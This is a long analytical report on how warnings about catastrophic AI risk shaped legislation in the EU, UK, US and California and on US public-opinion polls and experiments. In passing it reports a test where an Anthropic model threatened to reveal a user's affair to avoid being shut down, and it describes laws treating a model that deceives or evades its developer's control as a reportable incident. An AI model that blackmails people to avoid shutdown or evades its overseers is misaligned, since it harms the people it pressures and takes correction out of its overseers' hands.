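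In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the voluntary safety commitments set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI*. That October the G7 group of wealthy democracies published a code for AI developers, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Both documents use nearly the same words to describe the risk that AI could make weapons easier to develop, acquire or use.

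| Text | Wording on weapons | Wording on copying |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use" | "self-replicate" |
| G7 code, October 2023 | "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | "self-replicating" |
| EU recital, 2024 | "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | "self-replicating" |

The G7's drafters dropped the comma after "design", and the EU's drafters repeated the mistake. The link between the White House commitments and the G7 code is also on record, because Inflection AI, one of the seven companies that made the commitments, wrote in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on them. The EU recital's phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" comes instead from the declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park.

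Of the five cases, this one shows the clearest path from company promises to legal text. It starts with a document that companies negotiated with the White House, so the wording alone doesn't show which side suggested self-replication. Altman had mentioned it to the Senate two months earlier. The idea was also circulating outside American companies. According to Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, a 2024 Chinese technical standard told providers to be cautious about models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves.

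Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, overstated the G7 code's position when it took the code as tacit endorsement of the view that AI may be an existential risk. The largest disaster the code describes is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city", and it also lists bias and breaches of privacy among the risks developers should watch for. A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties of its own.

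Catastrophic risk became more prominent when experts turned the general duties into detailed guidance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, finished in July 2025, names four systemic risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The list does not include bias. The code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Campaigners accused large companies of weakening the code during drafting, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

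In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying many of the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring. The duties on general-purpose models had already begun to apply, so the rules on near-term harms, which were drafted first, were at risk of taking effect last. One reason for the proposed delay was that technical standards were late. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) also found company lobbying messages in the proposals. Neither explanation depends on talk of extinction having distracted anyone.

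### Bletchley and Biden's order

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in Downing Street on 24 May 2023. The official account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". Five months later, shortly before hosting the AI Safety Summit, Sunak said that in the most extreme cases humanity might lose control of AI completely. He added that people need not lose sleep over this and that Britain would not rush to regulate.

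The summit's declaration, signed by 28 countries and the EU, reflects both parts of that speech. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) says the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It also calls bias, privacy and fairness "critically important", and promises cooperation and research without binding any company. Both China and the United States signed it, which would probably have been much harder to achieve if it had created obligations.

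Britain's lasting response was to create the AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models. Ministers later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Britain had money and experts but few frontier companies to regulate, so an institute was an obvious choice whatever Altman and his colleagues had said in May. Still, its focus reflects their warnings more closely than most laws do.

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, to notify the government and share their safety test results. The order described models that could help amateurs make weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks or allow the "evasion of human control or oversight". Other sections dealt with discrimination by landlords, faulty decisions about public benefits and the treatment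 of workers.

In London on 1 November, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether a faulty algorithm that takes away an elderly man's health cover is not "existential for him". She was defending near-term concerns with a word used by people worried about catastrophic risk. The executive order supported her broad approach, since an administration can cover several subjects in one document without choosing between them.

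The reporting rule was binding because Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents demand information from industry, so he could act without Congress. His meetings with the heads of AI companies in 2023 may have influenced his choice of subject, and his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given Biden more to worry about.

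In 2024 four senators from both parties, including the Republican Mitt Romney, proposed a framework for extreme AI risks involving biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. A separate Senate group led by Chuck Schumer asked committees to define artificial general intelligence and estimate its dangers. Wasil and Durgin quote both documents. Neither led Congress to pass a law on frontier AI. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden had signed it.

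### Two letters and a veto in California

California's Senate Bill (SB) 1047 came closer than any other American measure to making the 2023 warnings enforceable. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Developers of these models would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Fortune (2024) reported that the state Assembly passed the bill 41 to 9 in August 2024.

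Lawmakers saw the insiders' warnings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began its official analysis of the bill with a June 2024 open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees say that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The letter could not have prompted the bill, however, because state senator Scott Wiener had introduced the bill in February.

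On 21 August two leading laboratories sent letters that disagreed about who should make such rules. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that weapons risks are a national security matter for the federal government. It suggested that states could deal with bias in hiring and with deepfakes. This division would have left catastrophic risk to Congress, which had passed no laws on it, and near-term risk to the states, which had already passed some. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

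Anthropic (2024) agreed that the federal government would in theory be the better regulator, but doubted that Congress would act in time. It thought serious misuse of AI might be possible in one to three years. In a letter to the governor signed by Amodei, the company wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. The letter was not a full endorsement. Legislators had already softened the bill at the urging of Anthropic and others, dropping a new regulatory division and narrowing the state's power to act before any harm occurred.

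Meta warned that the bill could make California a worse place to develop AI, according to ThePrint. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), some of California's Democrats in Congress said they still saw "substantial problems" after the amendments. Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI would probably have had to comply with it.

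Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and accepted that California might have to act without Congress, contrary to OpenAI's position. His main objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous as a large one, while the bill would apply strict standards to a large model doing something trivial. He wanted the law to consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, much as the EU's 2021 proposal had.

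Newsom also begins the message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Any governor would worry about driving them away, and the letters gave him many reasons to worry. It is impossible to tell how much the economic argument influenced him, but his later conduct casts doubt on the argument about size.

### The law that passed a year later

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, Newsom signed SB 53. Wiener wrote this bill too, following the recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened. It still uses the threshold of 10^26 operations that Newsom had criticised.

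| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations, with the fullest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or damage above $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion, in one incident |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent the harm | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents |
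| Independent audits | Compulsory | Not compulsory |

The main change was in how much the state could demand of developers. Newsom may have come to accept a size threshold, but it seems likelier that the liability and audits in SB 1047 had troubled him more than he indicated in his veto message. The expert group's report and another year of progress in AI had also given him better reasons to act.

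Even SB 53 became weaker on its way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists changes made to satisfy opponents, which removed independent audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and let companies keep private their assessments of models used only internally. Anthropic, unions, and AI safety groups supported the bill, while two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it.

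California's SB 53 uses the language of catastrophe more openly than the EU's text. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" requires both a minimum scale of harm and one of three causes: expert-level help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model "evading the control" of its developer or user (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* presents scale and cause as alternatives, which would make any escape from control a catastrophic risk, but the statute excludes an escape that causes no injury or damage.

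If a model deceives its developer, the deception can count as a "critical safety incident" before anyone is hurt, provided it happens outside a test and makes catastrophe materially more likely. The developer must then report it to the state within 15 days. A few years earlier, such deception was a subject for research papers. It clearly entered a statute because of concern about loss of control.

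Fifty deaths would be a terrible accident, but far smaller in scale than the disaster for civilisation that earlier speeches described. Legislators need an event that a court could recognise, and no one could prosecute a company after human extinction.

### Washington turns against state laws

At the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety. He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned governments about regulatory capture. American policy had already begun to change three weeks earlier, when Trump revoked Biden's order, but Vance's speech showed other governments that the change was deliberate.

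In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI. Supporters, including Senator Ted Cruz, argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. OpenAI had asked the White House in March for relief from state laws. That request seems inconsistent with its 2024 letter, which left hiring bias and deepfakes to the states.

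Amodei opposed the moratorium in the *New York Times* on 5 June. He called it "far too blunt an instrument" for such a fast-moving technology, and described a test in which Anthropic's own model had threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. He objected to removing state law without replacing it. He wanted a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish their safety policies, and accepted that it could then replace state rules.

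On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Other opponents had more influence over Republicans than Amodei did. Marsha Blackburn, a senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect children online, and musicians in her state relied on a 2024 law against cloned voices. She had negotiated a weaker version with Cruz before abandoning it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had also objected. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican in the House, said that people had "no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years, a concern closer to Amodei's.

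The senators were also less united than the vote suggests. After the compromise collapsed, they had little reason to defend the provision, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The moratorium threatened both frontier safety laws and deepfake laws, so people with very different fears had the same reason to oppose it.

Trump tried another approach on 11 December 2025, with an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, but this one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, threatened to withhold some broadband funding, and called for a proposal to Congress that would override state laws other than those on child safety. The only law it named as an example of excess was Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which addresses a near-term risk, rather than SB 53.

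New York's governor was evidently undeterred and signed the state's own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, later the same month. Federal preemption remained unsettled in 2026. That September, Common Dreams quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen as wanting to "pump the brakes" until mandatory safeguards and testing were in place, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill revived the argument over how much state law Congress should replace.

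### Deepfakes, hiring and chatbots

State legislators were already considering AI bills in 2018. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) divides bills from 2018 to 2022 into those that protect consumers and those that promote economic development. Delaware told its agencies to plan for jobs lost to AI, Illinois restricted the use of race in automated decisions about jobs and credit, and Colorado barred insurers from using discriminatory algorithms.

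They also overstate Idaho's 2019 law, describing it as a ban on algorithmic bias in bail and sentencing even though the bill was weakened before it became law. But their general picture is sound. Legislators wrote about discrimination, work and growth, and none of the examples concerns loss of control.

Democrats and liberals were more likely to support the consumer protection bills, while support for the development bills followed no clear party line. States with higher unemployment were less likely to adopt AI laws. Parinandi and colleagues attribute this to politicians' fear of seeming indifferent to jobs, but that is a guess about motives. Although the voting analysis covers only 32 roll calls, the findings suggest that ordinary politics shaped these laws more than any famous person's account of AI did.

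Deepfake laws spread faster because the victims were easy to identify and included politicians. Texas and California passed laws on election deepfakes in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. In the month before vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 laws on generative AI, mainly about deepfakes and people's digital likenesses, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

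Rules on hiring met more resistance because employers and software companies would have had to change how they worked. Framing a law around near-term risks does not guarantee that it will be strict or start on time. Colorado passed its broad law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but legislators delayed it before it could take effect.

The newest group of laws concerns chatbots. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes SB 53 and bills on companion chatbots and mental health treatment as part of a wider trend of state regulation. In October 2025, after parents had sued over their children's deaths, Newsom signed a law requiring companion chatbots to respond safely to talk of suicide. He vetoed a stricter bill the same day because he feared it might stop minors from using chatbots altogether. Injured users can sue the company under the law he signed, but the public has no such right under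 SB 53, which leaves penalties to the state's attorney general.

### A lawsuit and 41 ballots

In November 2026, both kinds of fear led to attempts to stop AI companies without waiting for Congress. On November 12, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to halt further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity, as Claims Journal reported that month in "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development".

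The warnings are useful to the plaintiffs whether or not they persuaded any legislators. However, they are better evidence that executives knew of a risk than that the risk is real, and a judge may well decide that a consumer law is unsuited to such a large question. Meta's chief executive, who spent years dismissing these warnings, now faces a suit that relies on them.

Nine days earlier, voters in 10 states had decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres. They sided against the data centres in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure" (November 2026), which uses a count by CNBC. Capital B's "Revolting Against Data Centers" (November 2026) reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

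Ballots do not record voters' reasons, so some voters may also have feared superintelligence. But the campaigns did not depend on that fear, and they took place in towns where somebody wanted to build. Because a local ban can stop a building while SB 53 cannot stop a model, the strongest limits on AI in late 2026 may have come from people worried about their water.

### Where catastrophe left a trace

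| Text | Trace of catastrophic framing | What it requires | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk", with weapons, control and self-replication in a recital | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports | In force, in stages |
| Bletchley Declaration | "Catastrophic" harm and "issues of control" | Nothing binding | Further summits and research |
| Biden's executive order | Weapons and evasion of human control | Reports on training and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
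| SB 1047 | Mass casualties | Reasonable care and audits | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | "Catastrophic risk", including loss of control | A published framework and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| State laws on deepfakes, hiring and chatbots | Little or none | Bans, labels, bias rules and safeguards | Many in force, some delayed |

The view of AI as a catastrophic risk did the most to change how legislators decide whom to regulate. The EU's 2021 proposal and most state laws regulate systems according to their use. A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 training operations applies whatever the use, which makes sense mainly if the model itself might be dangerous. Both California bills reused the 10^26 threshold from Biden's executive order, so it outlasted the order.

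The warnings had less influence on what companies must do. The laws that survived require testing, planning and reporting, much of which the leading laboratories already did. SB 53's opening findings describe published safety frameworks as an existing industry practice. Lobbying partly explains this, since companies fought audits and liability in both Brussels and Sacramento. So does uncertainty, since even supporters of regulation such as Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety methods worked well enough to make compulsory.

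Catastrophic risk did not replace near-term risk in these texts. The EU's recital and Biden's order list both, and California passed laws on frontier models and on companion chatbots within three weeks of each other. Cost and industry pressure are simpler explanations for the delays to rules on bias in Colorado and Brussels than talk of extinction is, though legislators might have written stricter rules if nobody had mentioned extinction.

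In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The law allows a large developer to weaken its safety framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

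## Did elite warnings change public opinion?

Americans worry more about AI than they did in 2015, and reading about extinction can raise that worry, at least for a few minutes. The evidence that the famous warnings caused the long-term rise is much weaker. Fear for humanity's survival had already grown before the two open letters of 2023, and it was no higher in April 2026 than in April 2023 on the question pollsters have repeated most often since then. Almost all the usable polls are American.

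### What repeated questions show

Most surveys of opinion on AI are snapshots, and Our World in Data warns that comparable figures over long periods are rare. Three series used the same or nearly the same words more than once:

- Monmouth University's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and Monmouth University (2023) both report how worried people were that intelligent machines could threaten the existence of the human race.
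- Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists six years of answers on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited.
- YouGov (2026) asked, as it had since 2023, how concerned people were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date of survey | Monmouth University: very or somewhat worried | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | YouGov: very or somewhat concerned |
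|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2015 | 44% | – | – |
| November 2021 | – | 37% (slightly different wording) | – |
| December 2022 | – | 38% | – |
| January 2023 | 55% | – | – |
| April 2023 | – | – | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | – | 52% | – |
| November 2023 | – | – | 43% |
| August 2024 | – | 51% | – |
| November–December 2024 | – | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | – | 50% | 43% |
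| March–April 2026 | – | – | 45% |
| June 2026 | – | 52% | – |

Monmouth's 11-point rise is larger than chance would normally produce, since the margin of error for the difference between the two samples is about 6.5 points. Its other results hardly moved. The share who thought AI would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72 to 73 per cent, and the share who expected more harm than good overall from 42 to 41 per cent. People had therefore become more worried about human survival in particular, as one would expect if the warnings from Musk and others had influenced them.

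But Monmouth conducted its second set of interviews in the last week of January 2023, before either open letter. The first set came after Musk, Gates and Altman had given their early warnings, so the 44 per cent already includes any effect of those. Any change between the two surveys could be due to warnings made in the eight years between them, or to anything else that happened in that time, including the release of ChatGPT, which 60 per cent of the 2023 sample had heard of. In 2023 the interviewers also asked new questions about ChatGPT, cheating at school and a possible AI regulator before they asked about human survival, and these may have made people more anxious.

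Monmouth's polls also provide a rough test of whether news coverage caused the worry. In both years, people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. If reports of warnings were the main cause, the first group should have been more worried. The test is weak because people who follow AI news also read about its benefits and tend to be better educated. In 2015, only 28 per cent of graduates were worried, compared with 54 per cent of people who had not gone beyond high school.

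Pew's measure of public concern about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and then stopped rising. Too much else happened in those eight months to attribute the increase to the warnings alone. The survey question is also about AI in daily life, so the results don't distinguish people annoyed by customer-service chatbots from people who fear extinction.

The national figure has been flat since 2023, but concern has moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64. Both groups could read the same speeches by Altman and Amodei, so the speeches alone are unlikely to explain both changes.

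YouGov's series is the best available test of the extinction statement of May 2023, because it includes polls from before and after. YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 adults on 3 April, 12 days after the date of the pause letter, and found that 46 per cent were concerned. When YouGov (2023) asked again on 20 November, 43 per cent were. Either the statement did not frighten many more people, or the effect had faded within six months. The pause letter might already have raised the April figure, but there is no earlier poll to compare it with.

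Concern about extinction was lowest, at 36 per cent, in the late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs describes. Altman and Amodei had both published optimistic essays that autumn, so the dip is consistent with the public following executives. But opinion of AI in general moved in much the same way. YouGov (2025) found that the share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025, and it was 46 per cent the next spring. The rise in fear of extinction seems to have been part of a wider turn against AI.

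YouGov draws its respondents from a panel of volunteers, and it asked the question at different points in its surveys. In April 2023 it was the third of three questions. In 2026 it came after at least 29 others, on subjects including deepfakes, weapons and conscious machines. A change of three or four points between two of these surveys is therefore weak evidence that public opinion changed.

### The polls of autumn 2026

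On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slower pace. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 adults that began the next day. In that poll, 17 per cent thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate, a total of 63 per cent. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival.

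The 10-point gap between the two polls, taken a fortnight apart, could come from their wording rather than a rise in fear. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and people can easily be somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen. Politico's respondents had to judge the size of the risk that AI could destroy humanity. A person who put that risk at 2 per cent might call it small and still be concerned. The gap disappears if we count only the strongest answers.

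| | Politico poll | Quinnipiac University |
|---|---|---|
| What people judged | The size of the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Their concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival |
| Headline figure | 63% | 73% |
| Weakest answer included | "Moderate" risk (26%) | "Somewhat concerned" (35%) |
| Without that answer | 37% | 38% |

Wording had caused similar confusion in 2023. Business Insider reported that 61 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll that May thought AI threatened humanity's existence, a month after YouGov had found 46 per cent. Even a broader question can produce a lower number. In a 2026 survey, YouGov found 41 per cent concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI alone, though the difference is within sampling error.

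Other polls that autumn did not include a direct question about extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it, and worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent chose "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow". A person could think AI is developing too fast because of data centres or job losses, so this 64 per cent is not comparable with Politico's 63 per cent.

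Pollsters asked only two relevant questions both before and after the September warnings, and neither was about extinction. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that in March 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and Quinnipiac found 53 per cent in September. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI had a negative impact on society rose from 36 to 39 per cent in a month, which is within the margin of error.

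In the same Reuters poll, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for slower development. The public's view of AI's everyday effects still barely changed, though people may have become more afraid of what future systems could do.

### Whose voters worry more

The clearest sign that leaders influence opinion may come from Donald Trump, who dismissed the warnings. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 70 per cent of his voters saw AI as a threat to humanity, compared with 60 per cent of Joe Biden's. In Politico's poll of September 2026, 60 per cent of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's. The totals are not comparable because the questions differed, but within each poll both parties' voters answered the same question, so it is reasonable to compare which side worried more.

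By 2026 Trump had called the warnings a hoax, and some of his supporters may have adopted his view. Another plausible explanation is that people worry more about a powerful technology when they distrust the president who oversees it. Republicans were out of power in 2023 and Democrats in 2026. The two groups of Trump voters also differ, since one had voted for him in 2020 and the other in 2024.

The AP-NORC results show a similar divide. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about half of Republicans. But in Politico's poll, 60 per cent of Trump's voters disagreed with him about the danger, which suggests that one leader's influence has limits.

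### Three experiments on the distraction hypothesis

Polls cannot show whether talk of extinction makes people care less about the harm AI is already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one.

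Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening sentences on one topic: existential risks, near-term risks such as bias, or AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and openings in the style of the *New York Times*.

The researchers then measured three beliefs. "Capability" was how likely people thought AI was to cause, or be able to cause, a given harm. "Likelihood" was how probable they thought the harm was within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. The researchers added the last two in the second study because they realised people might be mixing them together when answering the capability question.

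The table shows how the existential headlines changed the answers. The last column gives a p-value adjusted for the number of tests, because with so many comparisons, a few effects will look significant by chance.

| Belief | Study and scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
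| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause near-term harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of near-term harm | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of near-term harm | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

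The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about near-term harm, and in the first study they increased it. Reading that AI might escape human control may well make it easier to believe that AI can also spread lies or take jobs. In every group of the third study, people rated near-term harm as more likely than existential harm.

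The second study had one contrary result. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of near-term harm 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The drop is nearly 5 per cent of the scale's range, compared with 6 or 7 per cent for the increases in existential worry on the five-point scale, so if those count as real effects, this one deserves attention too.

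The third study did not reproduce this result. Its estimate was slightly positive, and judging by its p-values, a fall of more than about 0.2 points in either likelihood or impact is improbable. A simple average of the two impact results is about −0.16, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The second study included Britons and had each person rate one statement per category, while the third had Americans rate them all. Either difference might matter. People who had just read about the end of humanity may also have used the scale differently, rating job loss lower because it is a smaller event than extinction, not because they cared less about unemployment.

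These experiments are good evidence against the distraction hypothesis as a claim about readers' psychology. YouGov's polls are consistent with them. Between March and June 2025, concern about the end of humanity rose by six points, and the share of people who were very concerned about deepfakes also rose, from 58 to 63 per cent.

### Which messages make people act

People can believe that AI might be catastrophic and do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested several themes on 1,063 respondents to find messages that would mobilise people. They found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

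They suggest three psychological reasons. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay more attention to dangers they can connect with their own lives. They also found that few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after the open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to chatbots.

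Trippenbach and colleagues campaign on the subject. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say openly that they want the public to demand tighter rules. Extinction is their own strongest concern, so they can't have welcomed the finding that it was the weakest message. But organisations that design campaigns benefit from a finding that existing campaigns use the wrong theme. The psychological explanations come from other subjects, and the message test did not establish which of them applied.

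Their result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines changed beliefs slightly. If both are right, executives who talk about extinction may persuade people that AI is dangerous without giving them much reason to call a politician.

A longer and more personal form of persuasion may do more. At Harvard in March 2026, Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that superintelligence would kill everyone, then discussed objections and took questions for about 48 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, of the 89 people who estimated the risk both before and after the event, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved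 from one range to the next.

Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This pattern makes sense if the newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time, but ten experts are too few to support any conclusion about experts.

About 180 people attended, so the comparison leaves out half the audience. Those who stayed to answer had just spent an hour with a persuasive speaker, and some may have felt they were expected to give a higher number. Soares co-wrote the study with Greg Kestin, who chaired the discussion, which is another reason for someone else to repeat it.

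### Why a few headlines cannot stand in for years of news

An experiment lasting a few minutes can test whether a message changes people's answers, but it cannot measure how a decade of such messages has affected public opinion.

Hoes and Gilardi's participants answered soon after reading the headlines. The effect might have disappeared within a week, or it might have grown if they had read similar headlines every day. Repetition could also make people stop listening, as it did for one of the engineers Anthis and colleagues interviewed.

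The participants also had no choice about what to read. Outside an experiment, people can skip gloomy technology stories or read dozens of them, depending on their taste. By 2024 many people in the control group must also have already seen warnings of extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines, which could be much smaller than the effect of the first five.

The most important limitation for the distraction hypothesis is that the experiments did not test whether coverage of extinction displaces coverage of near-term harms. Front pages and Senate hearings have limited room, so a story about extinction can displace one about bias, and a hearing on superintelligence can take time from one on hiring software. Talk of catastrophe could therefore crowd out near-term harms in newsrooms and legislatures even if it never reduces readers' concern about them. Testing this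 would require measuring what editors and committees drop, as well as what readers think.

A better study would follow the same members of the public for a year or more. Researchers could pay a random half of them to read a weekly newsletter about catastrophic risk, then survey everyone several months after the newsletter ended.

### Other reasons for the rise

If the warnings did not cause most of the rise in concern, people might have grown warier from using AI and seeing it make mistakes. By February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans had used AI and 23 per cent used it regularly (YouGov 2026). But regular users are more positive about it. In June 2025, 51 per cent of those who used AI tools at least weekly expected a positive effect on society and 27 per cent a negative one. This may be because people who like AI choose to use it, so it does not show that use makes anyone more optimistic.

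Changes over time are more informative. Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023) compared polls from 2021 and 2023 and found that Americans had become much more wary of AI's effect on everyday life. They did not report knowing more about AI or having more daily contact with it, so personal experience does not explain the 2023 jump well. Personal experience may have mattered more for young adults since then. McClain's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) found that they were the most likely to think AI would be bad for society and for themselves.

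Fear of job losses fits the later trend well. Pew found that the share of adults expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64 per cent in 2024 to 71 per cent in 2026. Among those under 30 it rose from 61 to 73 per cent, while their general concern about AI rose from 39 to 55 per cent over the same period. Quinnipiac University (2026) recorded a steeper rise among all adults, from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026.

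People mostly seem to expect other people, rather than themselves, to lose jobs. In July 2023, YouGov found that 35 per cent of workers worried about losing their own job or hours. In spring 2026, it found that 36 per cent worried about losing work or pay. Job fears also cannot explain Monmouth's result, because expectations about jobs hardly changed between 2015 and 2023 while worry about human survival rose by 11 points.

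Job fears are partly connected to elite warnings. Amodei's May 2025 warning about entry-level office jobs may have raised public concern about AI, mainly through fear of unemployment rather than extinction.

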